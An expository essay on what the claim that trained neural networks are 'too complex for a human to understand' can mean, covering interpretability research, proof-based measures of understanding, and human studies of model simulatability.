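# What "too complex for a human to understand" means: one expert, a team, or no human ever

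## What does "too complex for a human to understand" leave open?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that no programmer chose. They are set by training, a procedure that runs the network on examples, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next attempt closer. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks, and so are many programs that sort photographs or estimate a patient's risk. People often say that a trained network is too complex for a human to understand. That can mean that one expert could not understand it in a week, that a team could not in a year, or that no human ever could. These claims need different evidence and have different consequences for anyone who has to check such a system.

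The claim is puzzling because people who have a trained network can inspect all of it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that they can read out every learned number and record how each internal component responds to any input. A neuroscientist with the same access to a brain would have a perfect map of it and an electrode on every cell. Each step in the network is arithmetic that a computer has already carried out, yet "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation". Beisbart (2026) writes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that even computer scientists struggle to see why a system produces a certain output for a given input.

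### What is inside a network

The basic unit is the neuron, which takes in several numbers and gives out one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice of function returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of zero, the total is −2 and the output is 0. Anyone who can multiply can check this. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. Training determines the values of the weights and constants, which researchers usually count together as parameters. AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories, has over 60 million parameters, and large language models have billions or trillions.

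A language model's training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next word of a text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. The developers wrote the procedure and chose the data, but they did not write the weights, so they have no design document to consult about what a particular weight is for.

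Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes and why it behaves as it does. Some researchers look for circuits, groups of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. They have had some success. Quanta Magazine lists procedures that researchers have identified for finding relevant earlier words in a sentence, recognising a word's grammatical function and doing simple arithmetic.

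An audit has a more practical aim, which is to examine a system and reach a stated conclusion about it that others can rely on. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* recounts a case that shows why auditors might want to see inside a system. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were right more often than the other methods. But another method produced rules in plain language, including one that would have sent patients with asthma home. These patients had done well in the data because the hospital had always put them in intensive care, and following the rule would have taken that care away. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, where it would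 have been much harder to find.

### Target, standard, people and tools

Calling a network too complex to understand is a little like calling a piano too heavy to lift. A piano is too heavy for one person alone, but probably not for four people, and not for one person with a crane. Four things must be specified before the claim about networks is definite enough to be true or false.

The phrase leaves open the target of understanding, which may be a single output, a recurring behaviour, one circuit or the whole network. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish knowing why a particular loan application failed from knowing what patterns are present in general. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates the entire model, its individual parts and the algorithm that trained it.

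Whether a model is too complex to understand can depend on what about it we want to explain. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard discusses Naive Bayes, a statistical method that records how often each feature (such as a word in a film review) occurs with each label (such as positive or negative) and combines these frequencies into a prediction. If such a model had a billion parameters, an expert could still explain how any one of them came out of the training data, since it is a proportion that anyone can recompute. But the expert could not tell by inspection why the model gives the outputs it does, because too many parameters contribute at once. Søgaard concludes that size alone is enough to make a model's predictions opaque, even if the model is a list of if-then rules. Lipton had similarly argued that a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

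The phrase also leaves open the standard, meaning the test someone must pass to count as having understood the target. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe experiments in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, or say what change would produce a different one. Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist, set a far higher standard when he told Nautilus that claiming some understanding of the network AlexNet would require some understanding of its 60 million weights. His own research applied a lower standard. Using a software toolkit he and his colleagues had built, he watched single neurons respond to a webcam picture and picked out one that seemed to respond to faces. Someone could reasonably hold that AlexNet is beyond understanding by the higher standard but that this neuron can be understood by the lower one.

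The effect of people and their time is easiest to see with an absurdly low standard, such as having read every weight once. At one weight per second, AlexNet takes about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of work for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. A hundred people could do it in about a month. The network is the same in both cases. (None of the hundred would understand anything at the end, which is a reason not to settle the question of time without settling the standard.)

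Tools can matter as much as the number of people studying a model. Researchers can change a network's weights, or record the internal activity that one prompt produces and insert it into the model's response to another. Quanta Magazine reports that they have used the second technique to find where a model stores certain facts. The results are sometimes confusing, because researchers can have strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model and still alter the model's knowledge of it by changing another part. When they switch off a component, others may compensate. Even so, an expert with these tools is in a very different position from one with only a printout of the weights, so a claim about what "an expert" could do in a week should also specify the tools.

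### Definitions with and without a clock

Philosophers of science had a definition that included some of these variables before the current wave of neural networks. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, discussed simulations in physics and chemistry, in which a computer carries out far more steps than a scientist could follow. He called a process epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time t when at least one element of the process that is relevant to knowledge is unknown to X at t.

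This definition sets a very high standard, since a single missing element is enough for opacity. Opacity is also relative to the agent and the time. An engineer to whom a network is opaque may find the missing element a few days later, and a colleague may have known it all along. Even membership of R depends on the agent, since one mathematician may need a particular step of a proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to mention. Humphreys kept a separate term, essential opacity, for processes that X could never fully know given the kind of being X is.

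Humphreys did make a claim about people in general, but he limited it to what they can do in practice. He wrote that the computations in most simulations are so fast and complex that "no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand the ...". Later in the same paper, he argued for keeping practice and principle apart. A weather model that needs a million years to run is useless for prediction, whatever it could do in principle. Humphreys also granted that better tools can end opacity. If mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that computers now solve numerically, the relation between the model and its application would no longer be opaque.

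Later writers have applied the definition to machine learning. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, a chapter that quotes it in full, attributes a high degree of epistemic opacity to machine learning models. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a time limit, calling a process opaque if the person responsible cannot survey its steps in a timely manner. He judges that language models are currently opaque in this sense to both users and engineers, since neither can follow the steps behind an output in real time. He is more tentative about whether they could follow those steps afterwards, saying only that this is not obvious in every context that matters.

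Humphreys's t is the moment at which someone does or does not know something, whereas the claim that an expert could not understand a network in a week is about how long the work of understanding it would take. Lipton comes closer to this second idea. In the strictest sense of transparency that he considers, a person could step through every calculation behind a prediction in "reasonable" time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but suggests that human limits keep the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude.

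The range Lipton leaves open is wide enough to cover the whole difference between the one-expert claim and the team claim. One expert working for a week puts in 40 hours. Ten people working for a year put in 20,000 hours, which is 500 times as much, or a little under three orders of magnitude.

Doshi-Velez and Kim list time and expertise among the factors that may determine what kind of explanation a task needs, and they offer these factors as hypotheses for researchers to test. A decision at a hospital bedside allows very little time, while a scientist studying a large biological data set may have hours or days. Clinicians, ethicists and engineers also bring different background knowledge to the same model. The longest period they mention is days, and the user they have in mind is one person who receives an explanation, so their list does not cover a team that spends a year producing one.

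In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, defines a black box as either a function "too complicated for any human to comprehend" or a proprietary function, and adds that deep learning models tend to be the first kind. Her definition doesn't specify how much time or which tools the human has, or how to test comprehension. "Any human" could also mean either people taken one at a time or people working together, and in an appendix she writes "a human" instead.

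This does not weaken her own argument much. She wants courts and hospitals to use models whose form is simple enough for the people who rely on them, and a judge deciding a case will not have a year and a staff of specialists to study the model. But it is a mistake to take the definition out of that setting and treat it as a finding about what specialists could achieve.

### Secrecy and lack of training

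Rudin's other kind of black box is the proprietary model, which outsiders cannot understand, however simple it is, because its owner keeps it secret. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. She cites evidence that COMPAS is not complicated, and reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. When a complicated model is public, outsiders at least know its variables and form, and can start to analyse its parts. Some models are both complicated and secret, and Rudin points out that a company whose model is simple enough to reverse-engineer has a reason to make it more complicated.

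In her 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'*, Jenna Burrell distinguishes opacity caused by secrecy, by a lack of technical training, and by the way machine learning works at scale. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* identifies the third kind as a variant of Humphreys's notion, and concludes that policy should consider the source of the opacity. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and teaching or hiring deals with a lack of training, but a qualified person with full access still faces the complexity.

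In conversation, people mix up the different reasons a model can be hard to understand. Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, told Nautilus about a neural network his group had built for a large insurance corporation. He said they could not explain it to the client because the client's people "didn't have the training in machine learning". The article adds that training might not have helped, since the model was a neural network. The client eventually chose a less accurate, rule-based model. The episode is very weak evidence about human limits, because it shows that untrained people could not follow a network, while all three claims about complexity concern people who have the training and can see the weights.

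### Three readings and their logic

Once secrecy and lack of training are out of the way, and the target, the standard and the tools are fixed, three claims remain:

- The one-expert reading: no single qualified person could understand the target within a stated short time, such as a week.
- The team reading: no group of specialists could understand it within a stated longer time, such as a year.
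- The in-principle reading: no human or group of humans could understand it with any amount of time.

The in-principle reading entails the team reading, because a team with a year is one of the groups it covers. The team reading entails the one-expert reading, because if an expert could meet the standard alone in 40 hours, a team that included that expert could meet it within the year.

This last step depends on applying the same standard to a team as to one expert. It works if a team passes by producing what the test requires, however its members divide the labour. If every member had to be able to give the full explanation unaided, an expert might pass alone but fail as part of a team, and the entailment would no longer hold. Scientists already accept divided understanding. Humphreys mentions proofs and procedures that groups verify in portions, so that no one person understands the whole.

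Something too complex for one expert may be within a team's reach, and a team's failure doesn't show that no human could ever succeed. One person couldn't read AlexNet's weights in a week, but a large team could in a year. At the same speed, reading the weights of a trillion-weight model would take about 139,000 person-years. That is beyond any ordinary team, but it doesn't show that the task is impossible for people with enough time. Understanding is harder than reading, and for some systems and some standards of understanding, what a team can't understand in a year may well be beyond humans forever, but that claim needs a separate argument.

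A success is therefore much more informative than a failure. If one expert understands a target in a week, all three readings are false for that target, that standard and those tools. If a team understands it in a year, the team and in-principle readings are false, but the one-expert reading may still be true. An expert who gives up after a week provides some evidence for the one-expert reading, which is the weakest, but hardly any for the in-principle reading, which is the strongest. Even a team that fails for a year could succeed the year after. People who say "ever" usually also mean to include tools that nobody has built yet, which makes their claim stronger and even harder to support with a failed attempt.

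Schliesser (2026, *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*) regards opacity as pragmatic, meaning that it reflects a trade-off between the value of an output and the effort of following the steps that led to it. He allows in passing that it could instead be "ontological", a feature of the process itself. The one-expert and team readings are naturally pragmatic claims about what people can understand with a given amount of work. Anyone who asserts the in-principle reading has to show that no amount of work would be enough.

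### From short-term memory to "impossible"

Arguments about complexity can move from the weakest reading to the strongest without any new evidence. Søgaard's otherwise careful paper has an example. He calls a network inference-opaque when expert humans cannot, upon inspection, say why in general it predicts a given output from a given input. He thinks size produces this opacity because people cannot be expected to familiarise themselves with so many parameters and obviously cannot hold them all in short-term memory. That is a sound reason to doubt that an expert could explain a large network by inspecting it.

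Søgaard then writes that this is in line with Humphreys, who he says calls a process opaque when it is "impossible for a scientist" to know all the relevant factors. But in Humphreys's 2009 paper, "opaque" means only that an agent does not know them at a certain time, and impossibility is part of the separate definition of "essentially opaque". So within two paragraphs the claim has changed from what an expert cannot say upon inspection to what a scientist cannot possibly know. Søgaard does not conclude that large networks will always be opaque, and he goes on to discuss how far explanation methods can reduce the problem. But a reader who remembers only the sentence about impossibility will come away with something close to the in-principle reading, based on a fact about short-term memory.

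Short-term memory limits how much one person can think about at one moment. People work around this limit by writing things down, dividing up the work and naming large groups of details so that they can think about each group as one thing. Anyone arguing from the memory limit to "no human ever" would have to show that none of these methods would help enough with a trained network. They would also have to show that understanding a network requires going through its parameters, as Yosinski's remark about the 60 million numbers suggests, and that no shorter account of what the network does would meet the standard.

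## What counts as having understood a trained network?

People use at least five tests of whether someone understands a trained network. The person may have to predict its output on new inputs, say what an intervention would change, explain the network to somebody else, rebuild its mechanism by hand, or prove a bound on its behaviour, such as a guarantee that it is right at least 95% of the time. Someone can pass one test and fail another, even for a network that does almost nothing.

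### Five tests of one small network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has about 8,300 parameters. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

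The researchers then worked out how the networks do it. A transformer's attention step gives each item in the input a share of influence over the output. In these networks, a number's share is about 3.4 times that of a number one lower. If the input is 50, 3, 49 and 20, about 77% of the attention goes to the 50, 23% to the 49 and practically none to the others. A copying step then raises the score of each number according to the attention it received. The number with the highest score, 50, becomes the output.

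Suppose two people take the five tests. One knows only that the network returns the largest number, and the other also knows about the attention and copying steps.

| Test | Knows only the task | Also knows the two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for a new input | Passes, with 99.92% of answers right | Passes |
| Say what happens if a researcher removes the part of attention that depends on a number's position | Fails | Passes: almost nothing changes |
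| Explain the network so that a listener can answer the same question | Fails | Passes |
| Build a network by hand that works in the same way | Fails | Passes in outline, but not for the details of copying |
| Prove a lower bound on accuracy | Passes, by running all 16.8 million inputs | Passes with far less computation, but with a weaker bound |

The network is good at the task, so someone who knows only the task can predict its outputs. Prediction is therefore a poor test of understanding for any accurate network, unless the examiner chooses inputs on which the network might fail, such as 49, 49, 49 and 50. Someone who knows the mechanism can see that the margin here is narrow, because at the average rate the 50 gets only about 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the other 47%.

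Gross and colleagues also found that the copying step can favour the wrong number when the number to copy is below about 7. This matters only if all four numbers are that small, as they are in about 0.01% of inputs. The average network gets 0.08% of inputs wrong, so most of its errors must have some other cause. Even someone who knows both steps would struggle to list those errors in advance.

Knowing the task is enough to pass the intervention test if the examiner replaces the 50 with a 40, but not if the examiner changes the network. In one such change, Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of attention to zero, and average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. This is what one would expect if attention depends on a number's size and not on its place in the sequence.

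*Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) summarises two philosophical accounts of scientific understanding that support this kind of test. Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a theory if they can reason about its consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Finnur Dellsén holds that understanding a phenomenon involves grasping a model of what depends on what.

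A test of explanation has to specify what the listener must be able to do afterwards. Anyone can repeat "it attends to the largest number and copies it" without being able to predict what would happen if a researcher changed the attention step. Asking the listener to rebuild the network is also an ambiguous test, because a competent programmer could build one that finds the largest number without ever looking at the trained one or learning how it works.

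Proof gives the oddest result, because someone who knows less about the network can prove a better bound by having a computer run every input, which requires no understanding. This works only because the network is so small. An examiner who wants to use proof to measure understanding has to limit the proof's length.

### Wilkenfeld's account: understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression* (2018), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof for an exam. The proof showed that a system of logic is sound, meaning it never leads from true statements to a false one. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers only the proof's strategy and the rules of the system, and can work out the rest.

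Wilkenfeld thinks understanding consists in this ability. On his definition, one person understands something better than another in a given context to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. She needs both the representation and a process for unpacking it. The logician's few remembered facts would be useless to her if she forgot how to do a proof by induction.

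A list of all 16.8 million outputs would record every answer a largest-number network gives, but someone who memorised it would be in the same position as the student. The rule "it returns the largest number" predicts nearly the whole list in a few words. The account in terms of attention and copying is slightly longer, but it also predicts the results of interventions. Which of the two gives a better understanding depends on what the person needs to know, since facts about attention are useful to someone who plans to modify the network but not to someone who only wants the largest number.

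Wilkenfeld argues that a mental state too complicated for a person to have can't be what we mean when we say that the person understands something. We say that people understand heat as the motion of molecules, although nobody keeps track of the individual molecules. By the same reasoning, anyone who understands AlexNet must do so through something much simpler than its 60 million weights, so Yosinski's standard is reasonable only if it allows a summary of them.

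Wilkenfeld also allows that scientists who need a computer can still understand what they are computing, because they know what kind of result to expect, know the theory well enough to use the computer properly, and remember the results. Someone who knows only which button starts the program understands little. An expert who uses software to alter a network's internal activity could likewise get credit for understanding the network, based on what she can do with the findings.

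Shorter representations can be harder to use, which is a difficulty for measuring understanding by the length of a description. The Sheffer stroke, a connective that means "not both", can express all of propositional logic on its own, but even "A or B" becomes a clumsy formula. Wilkenfeld replies that only compression that people can unpack counts towards understanding, and that most of us could use such a system only by brute memorisation. This seems right, but it makes the measure depend on human psychology as well as on length.

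### Queloz and Beckmann on why human understanding is so compressed

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, agree that understanding and compression go together but deny that they are the same. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records to three laws by finding patterns in how the planets move. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by rewriting them in shorthand, but would have used patterns in the notation and learned nothing about the planets.

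They define understanding as having a mental model of how the parts of a domain are related, one that helps its owner predict and compress data about the domain. Compression follows because there is no need to store separately what one can predict. They call it the "shadow" of the mental model. To make this precise, they use a standard formula from information theory for the total length of a description:

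L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to write down whatever the model fails to predict. The model compresses the data if their sum is smaller than L(D), the length of the data without a model.

In the largest-number network, for example, each output takes 6 bits to record because there are 64 possibilities, so the full list of outputs takes about 100 million bits. The rule "it returns the largest number" takes very few bits, but it needs a list of exceptions. An average network has about 13,400 exceptions, and each takes 30 bits to record (24 for the input and 6 for the wrong answer), or about 400,000 bits in total. The rule and its exceptions are therefore about 250 times shorter than the full list, and nearly all of that length is the exceptions. Someone who found out why the network makes these mistakes could shorten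 the description further.

Queloz and Beckmann then ask why people prefer understanding in such a compressed form. Limited memory is part of the answer, but they think it would only rule out overwhelmingly complex models and would not explain the preference for a few elegant principles. Their explanation is social. People have to decide whom to trust and whom to learn from, usually before seeing much of anyone's record. An expert therefore needs to be able to demonstrate her understanding in a conversation, and a teacher needs to convey it in a lesson. Both are easier if the understanding consists of a few general principles.

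Queloz and Beckmann expect that when accuracy matters most and nobody requires a model to be easy to demonstrate or teach, the result will be "opaque understanding", which combines high predictive power with complexity that nobody can communicate. They think many deep learning systems and large climate models have reached this state.

The term describes the understanding that a neural network may have of its subject, such as language or the weather, not how well people understand the network. The argument gives a reason to expect that training will often produce mechanisms that can't be taught in a lesson, but it doesn't measure how hard any particular network is to study, and it allows for exceptions. The largest-number networks are an exception, because their main mechanism can be stated in a sentence even though nobody trained them to be easy to teach.

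Queloz and Beckmann list five signs of understanding: concise explanation from principles, accurate prediction, success on hard cases, good answers to "what if" questions, and errors that follow a pattern. They regard these as fallible evidence of one underlying state, and say that it is difficult, at least for humans, to show all of them consistently without a mental model. That is a good reason to use several tests together. A person who knows only that the network returns the largest number could predict its outputs, but could not answer questions about the effects of an intervention.

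### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Wilkenfeld suggested that his account could in principle be used to quantify understanding. Gross and colleagues tried something close to this with their largest-number networks. They wrote proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some value b, and measured each proof's length and tightness. They approximated length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check the proof on a particular network, and defined tightness as b divided by the true accuracy.

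Both measures are necessary because each is trivial to satisfy alone. An empty proof shows that accuracy is at least zero. Checking every input gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. The researchers thought that someone who understands the mechanism should be able to do better than either by using it to skip most of the checking. They devised 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks.

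One strategy uses the network's division into an attention part, a copying part and a direct path from input to output that contributes very little. The researchers showed that it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all such inputs formed from a longer list's numbers, it must be right on the longer list too. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

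Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. For example, much smaller numbers get very little attention, so a proof can assume the worst case for all of them at once instead of checking each one. One such proof takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70.2%. Without a trick for combining the errors more carefully, the figure falls to 34.9%, and some of the other short proofs guarantee practically nothing.

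The researchers also estimated how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully. The count is about a billion for the proof that checks everything, because that proof treats the score of every possible answer to every input as a separate fact. The proof that guarantees 95.3% leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs therefore tended to involve more understanding. The accuracy of the explanation also mattered. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number, and even at the same length, these gave tighter guarantees for networks in which the assumption was closer to the truth. The relationship was loose, accounting for about 41% of the variation in the group of proofs with the clearest trend.

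This makes "understanding" more definite, but it gives two numbers instead of one, the strength of the guarantee and the length of the proof. There is no obvious way to decide whether a 95% guarantee reflects more or less understanding than a 70% guarantee from a proof sixteen times shorter.

A weak guarantee is also ambiguous. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately, a proof had to allow for the worst way the small errors could combine. This worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. In practice the errors mostly cancelled out or stayed small, but the researchers had no short argument that they must. It seems harsh to say that someone doesn't understand the attention step for lack of such an argument if they can explain the step and predict the effect of changing it.

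The copying step is a better case for the strict standard. The researchers couldn't shorten the part of the proof that deals with it, and they attribute such failures to parts of the network that they do not understand mechanistically. They knew that the step copies, but not how it copies 64 different numbers when the network has only 32 coordinates to represent them. Trying to write a short proof exposed this gap, which a listener might well have missed because "copies" sounds like an explanation.

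### Attempts to go further

The study was limited to a toy task and to networks with a single layer and none of the ordinary neurons found in language models. Gross and colleagues say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Later work has extended the method, mostly to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that learn a rule for combining two elements into a third, such as adding hours on a clock or performing one shuffle of a deck after another. It obtained useful guarantees for a majority of the networks. In one example, a proof based on one interpretation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while a proof based on a rival interpretation guaranteed 0%. This is strong evidence that the first interpretation captures more of what makes the network accurate, although the rival could still be partly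 right.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats short proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations for accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced them. Two 2026 papers also address formal guarantees: *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, on the automatic discovery of circuits, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, by Greenspan, Berman and colleagues.

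The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, takes a different approach to the problem of worst cases. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, replaces proofs with estimates. A researcher must estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its structure, without running it on a sample of inputs. ARC asks whether the estimate is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. For full understanding, ARC also requires what it calls surprise accounting, in which the explanation must leave no more unexplained coincidence, measured in bits, than training had to put into the network.

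ARC's simplest example is a 10-parameter network that picks out the smaller of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000. The explanation relies on 14 bits of facts about the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 bits of comparisons between quantities derived from them, and about 22 bits for two pairs of quantities that are almost exactly equal. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about what training had to supply, so ARC is fairly comfortable claiming full understanding.

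The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they "more-or-less" fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but did not succeed. That network takes ten numbers and gives the position of the second-largest, with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons compute. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, and another tracks the largest with one recent number left out. They used this idea to design their own network, which has 22 neurons and reaches 99% accuracy. But they could not match most of the trained neurons to the ones they had designed, and they could not estimate the trained network's accuracy in a way that competed with sampling. ARC says it would consider such an estimate a major research breakthrough.

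### Different standards, different verdicts

A person who knows the task can predict the output of the 432-parameter network 95.3% of the time, without an hour's study. ARC's researchers passed the test of building a network for the same task, and theirs performed better than the original. They also partly explained how the trained network works, but a group of specialists failed by ARC's own standard. The network is not too complex for a team to understand if the standard is prediction. One serious attempt to meet ARC's standard has failed, which is not enough to show that no team could succeed in a year.

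Size alone is a poor guide to whether researchers will say they understand a network. The largest-number networks have about 19 times as many parameters as the one ARC failed to understand, yet a person can learn their main mechanism in a few minutes. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that the larger networks would pass ARC's test. But headlines saying that researchers "understand" a network with 8,300 parameters and "cannot understand" one with 432 could both be accurate.

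The strictest standard does not always matter. Anyone can estimate the average accuracy of the 432-parameter network by running it on random inputs and counting the errors, so being unable to derive the figure from the network's structure matters little. Sampling is much less helpful with rare failures. If a network goes wrong on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. To rule out such a failure, an auditor needs to know something about the mechanism, and predicting the usual output would not help.

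## What can one expert understand in a day, a week or a month?

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. This is the strictest of his tests of transparency, and the time a person would need is easy to calculate.

### Doing the arithmetic by hand

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the network uses almost every weight in one multiplication and one addition, which comes to about 3 billion operations. A person who did one operation per second and never rested would need

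3,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,536,000 seconds per year ≈ 95 years

Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year would need 417 years. Both figures are for a single token, but the network has to process every token of the prompt. For a ten-token prompt, a person would need about 950 years without rest to reach the first token of the reply. GPT-2 XL is also small compared with the models that companies sell today.

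At the same speed, one person could work out a single output for networks of about these sizes:

| Time available | Operations | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| A day (8 hours) | 28,800 | 14,400 weights |
| A week (40 hours) | 144,000 | 72,000 weights |
| A month (167 hours) | 600,000 | 300,000 weights |

One expert could understand a network about 20 times as large in a month as in a day, but GPT-2 XL is 5,000 times the size of that larger network. For language models, this test therefore gives the same result whether "reasonable" means a day, a week or a month.

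A short decision list is at the other extreme. To use the three-rule model of rearrest that Rudin describes, someone looks up a defendant's age and number of past crimes and checks a few conditions. This takes well under a minute, and by then the person has seen the whole model.

Lipton points out that simulating one prediction and taking in the whole model can require very different amounts of work. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have about a million endpoints. A person can follow one path in a minute or so, but would need seven working weeks to read all the endpoints at one per second. GPT-2 XL has no similarly short path, because it uses nearly all of its weights to produce every token.

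Some researchers still use the test as a design rule. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares several kinds of simple model, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. It also includes a method that searches for mathematical formulas short enough for a person to inspect.

A person may still be able to understand a network that fails the test, by some other standard. Gross and colleagues trained networks to pick the largest number in a list. Working out one answer by hand for one of these networks could take up to 18 hours, but someone who knows how they work can give nearly every answer at a glance.

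Passing the test doesn't show much either. ARC's specialists failed, by their own standard, to understand a 432-parameter network. Yet a person could calculate one of its outputs in under two and a half hours, even if the network used every parameter once for each of its ten inputs.

### People calculating with very small models

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) ran the test on 1,000 people recruited online. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Each participant received three models with yes-or-no outputs: a decision tree, a logistic regression (which computes one weighted sum and converts it into a probability) and a tiny neural network. For the regression and the network, participants followed a form through every multiplication and addition, and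 the instructions suggested typing the hardest formula into Google.

After participants calculated an answer, the researchers changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer. Participants could see their earlier sums for the regression and the network but had no form for redoing them.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
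| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and about 25% in the last. With the network, participants did not do significantly better than chance after the change. Some spent more than half an hour on it. The researchers had planned to include models with ten inputs, but reduced the maximum to five because pilot participants took so long.

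Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. They caution that only the neural networks in their study needed that many, so the difficulty could have come from the kind of model rather than the number of operations. GPT-2 XL needs about 30 million times as many operations for one token.

The participants were not experts, and an expert would surely make fewer slips in arithmetic. But the results also suggest that doing the arithmetic is a poor way to learn what a network does. Of the 556 people who got the network's original answer right, only 61% could say what it would do after a small change, compared with 83% for the decision tree. (Some of the 556 will have guessed, which makes the gap harder to interpret.)

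### What slows readers down

Two explanations of the same length can take very different amounts of time to read. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured this with sets of if-then rules in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble the output of a machine learning system that recommends meals or medicines. The recommendations were for aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments but excluded all but 367 from the analysis, mainly for failing the practice questions.

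Each new concept that the rules introduced, such as a combination of conditions that several rules relied on, added about six seconds to the time people needed to answer correctly. Each additional line added only about one second, and repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect on response time. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

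People were also slower when a concept had a name than when the rules spelled it out each time, by about 8 seconds in the meal experiment and 13 in the medicine one. This counts slightly against the idea that people can get around the limits of short-term memory by naming groups of details. But these participants were new to each name and saw it used only twice. An expert who works with the same concepts for a month would have much more opportunity to benefit from naming them.

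### Does seeing inside help people catch mistakes?

An auditor may care more about noticing when a model is wrong than about predicting its usual output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 lay participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model multiplied each fact about an apartment by a fixed weight and added the results. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The researchers varied whether the model used two facts or eight, and whether participants could see the weights.

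In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see inside the two-fact model were the best at predicting their model's output. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who had the eight-fact model and couldn't see inside it, although following the model would have made their own estimates more accurate.

Seeing inside the model also made people worse at correcting a large error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overvalued a fictional apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the model's price than those who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, had the same result.

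The researchers suspected that the visible numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw inside it corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants were also told in a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing inside nearly disappeared.

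This fits another result from the first two experiments, in which people who could see all eight amounts were the worst at predicting the model's output. A machine learning expert would probably have noticed the problem with bathrooms, but a model with more than eight visible numbers could still overload her in the same way. Even if she could predict the model in ordinary cases, she might not catch its errors.

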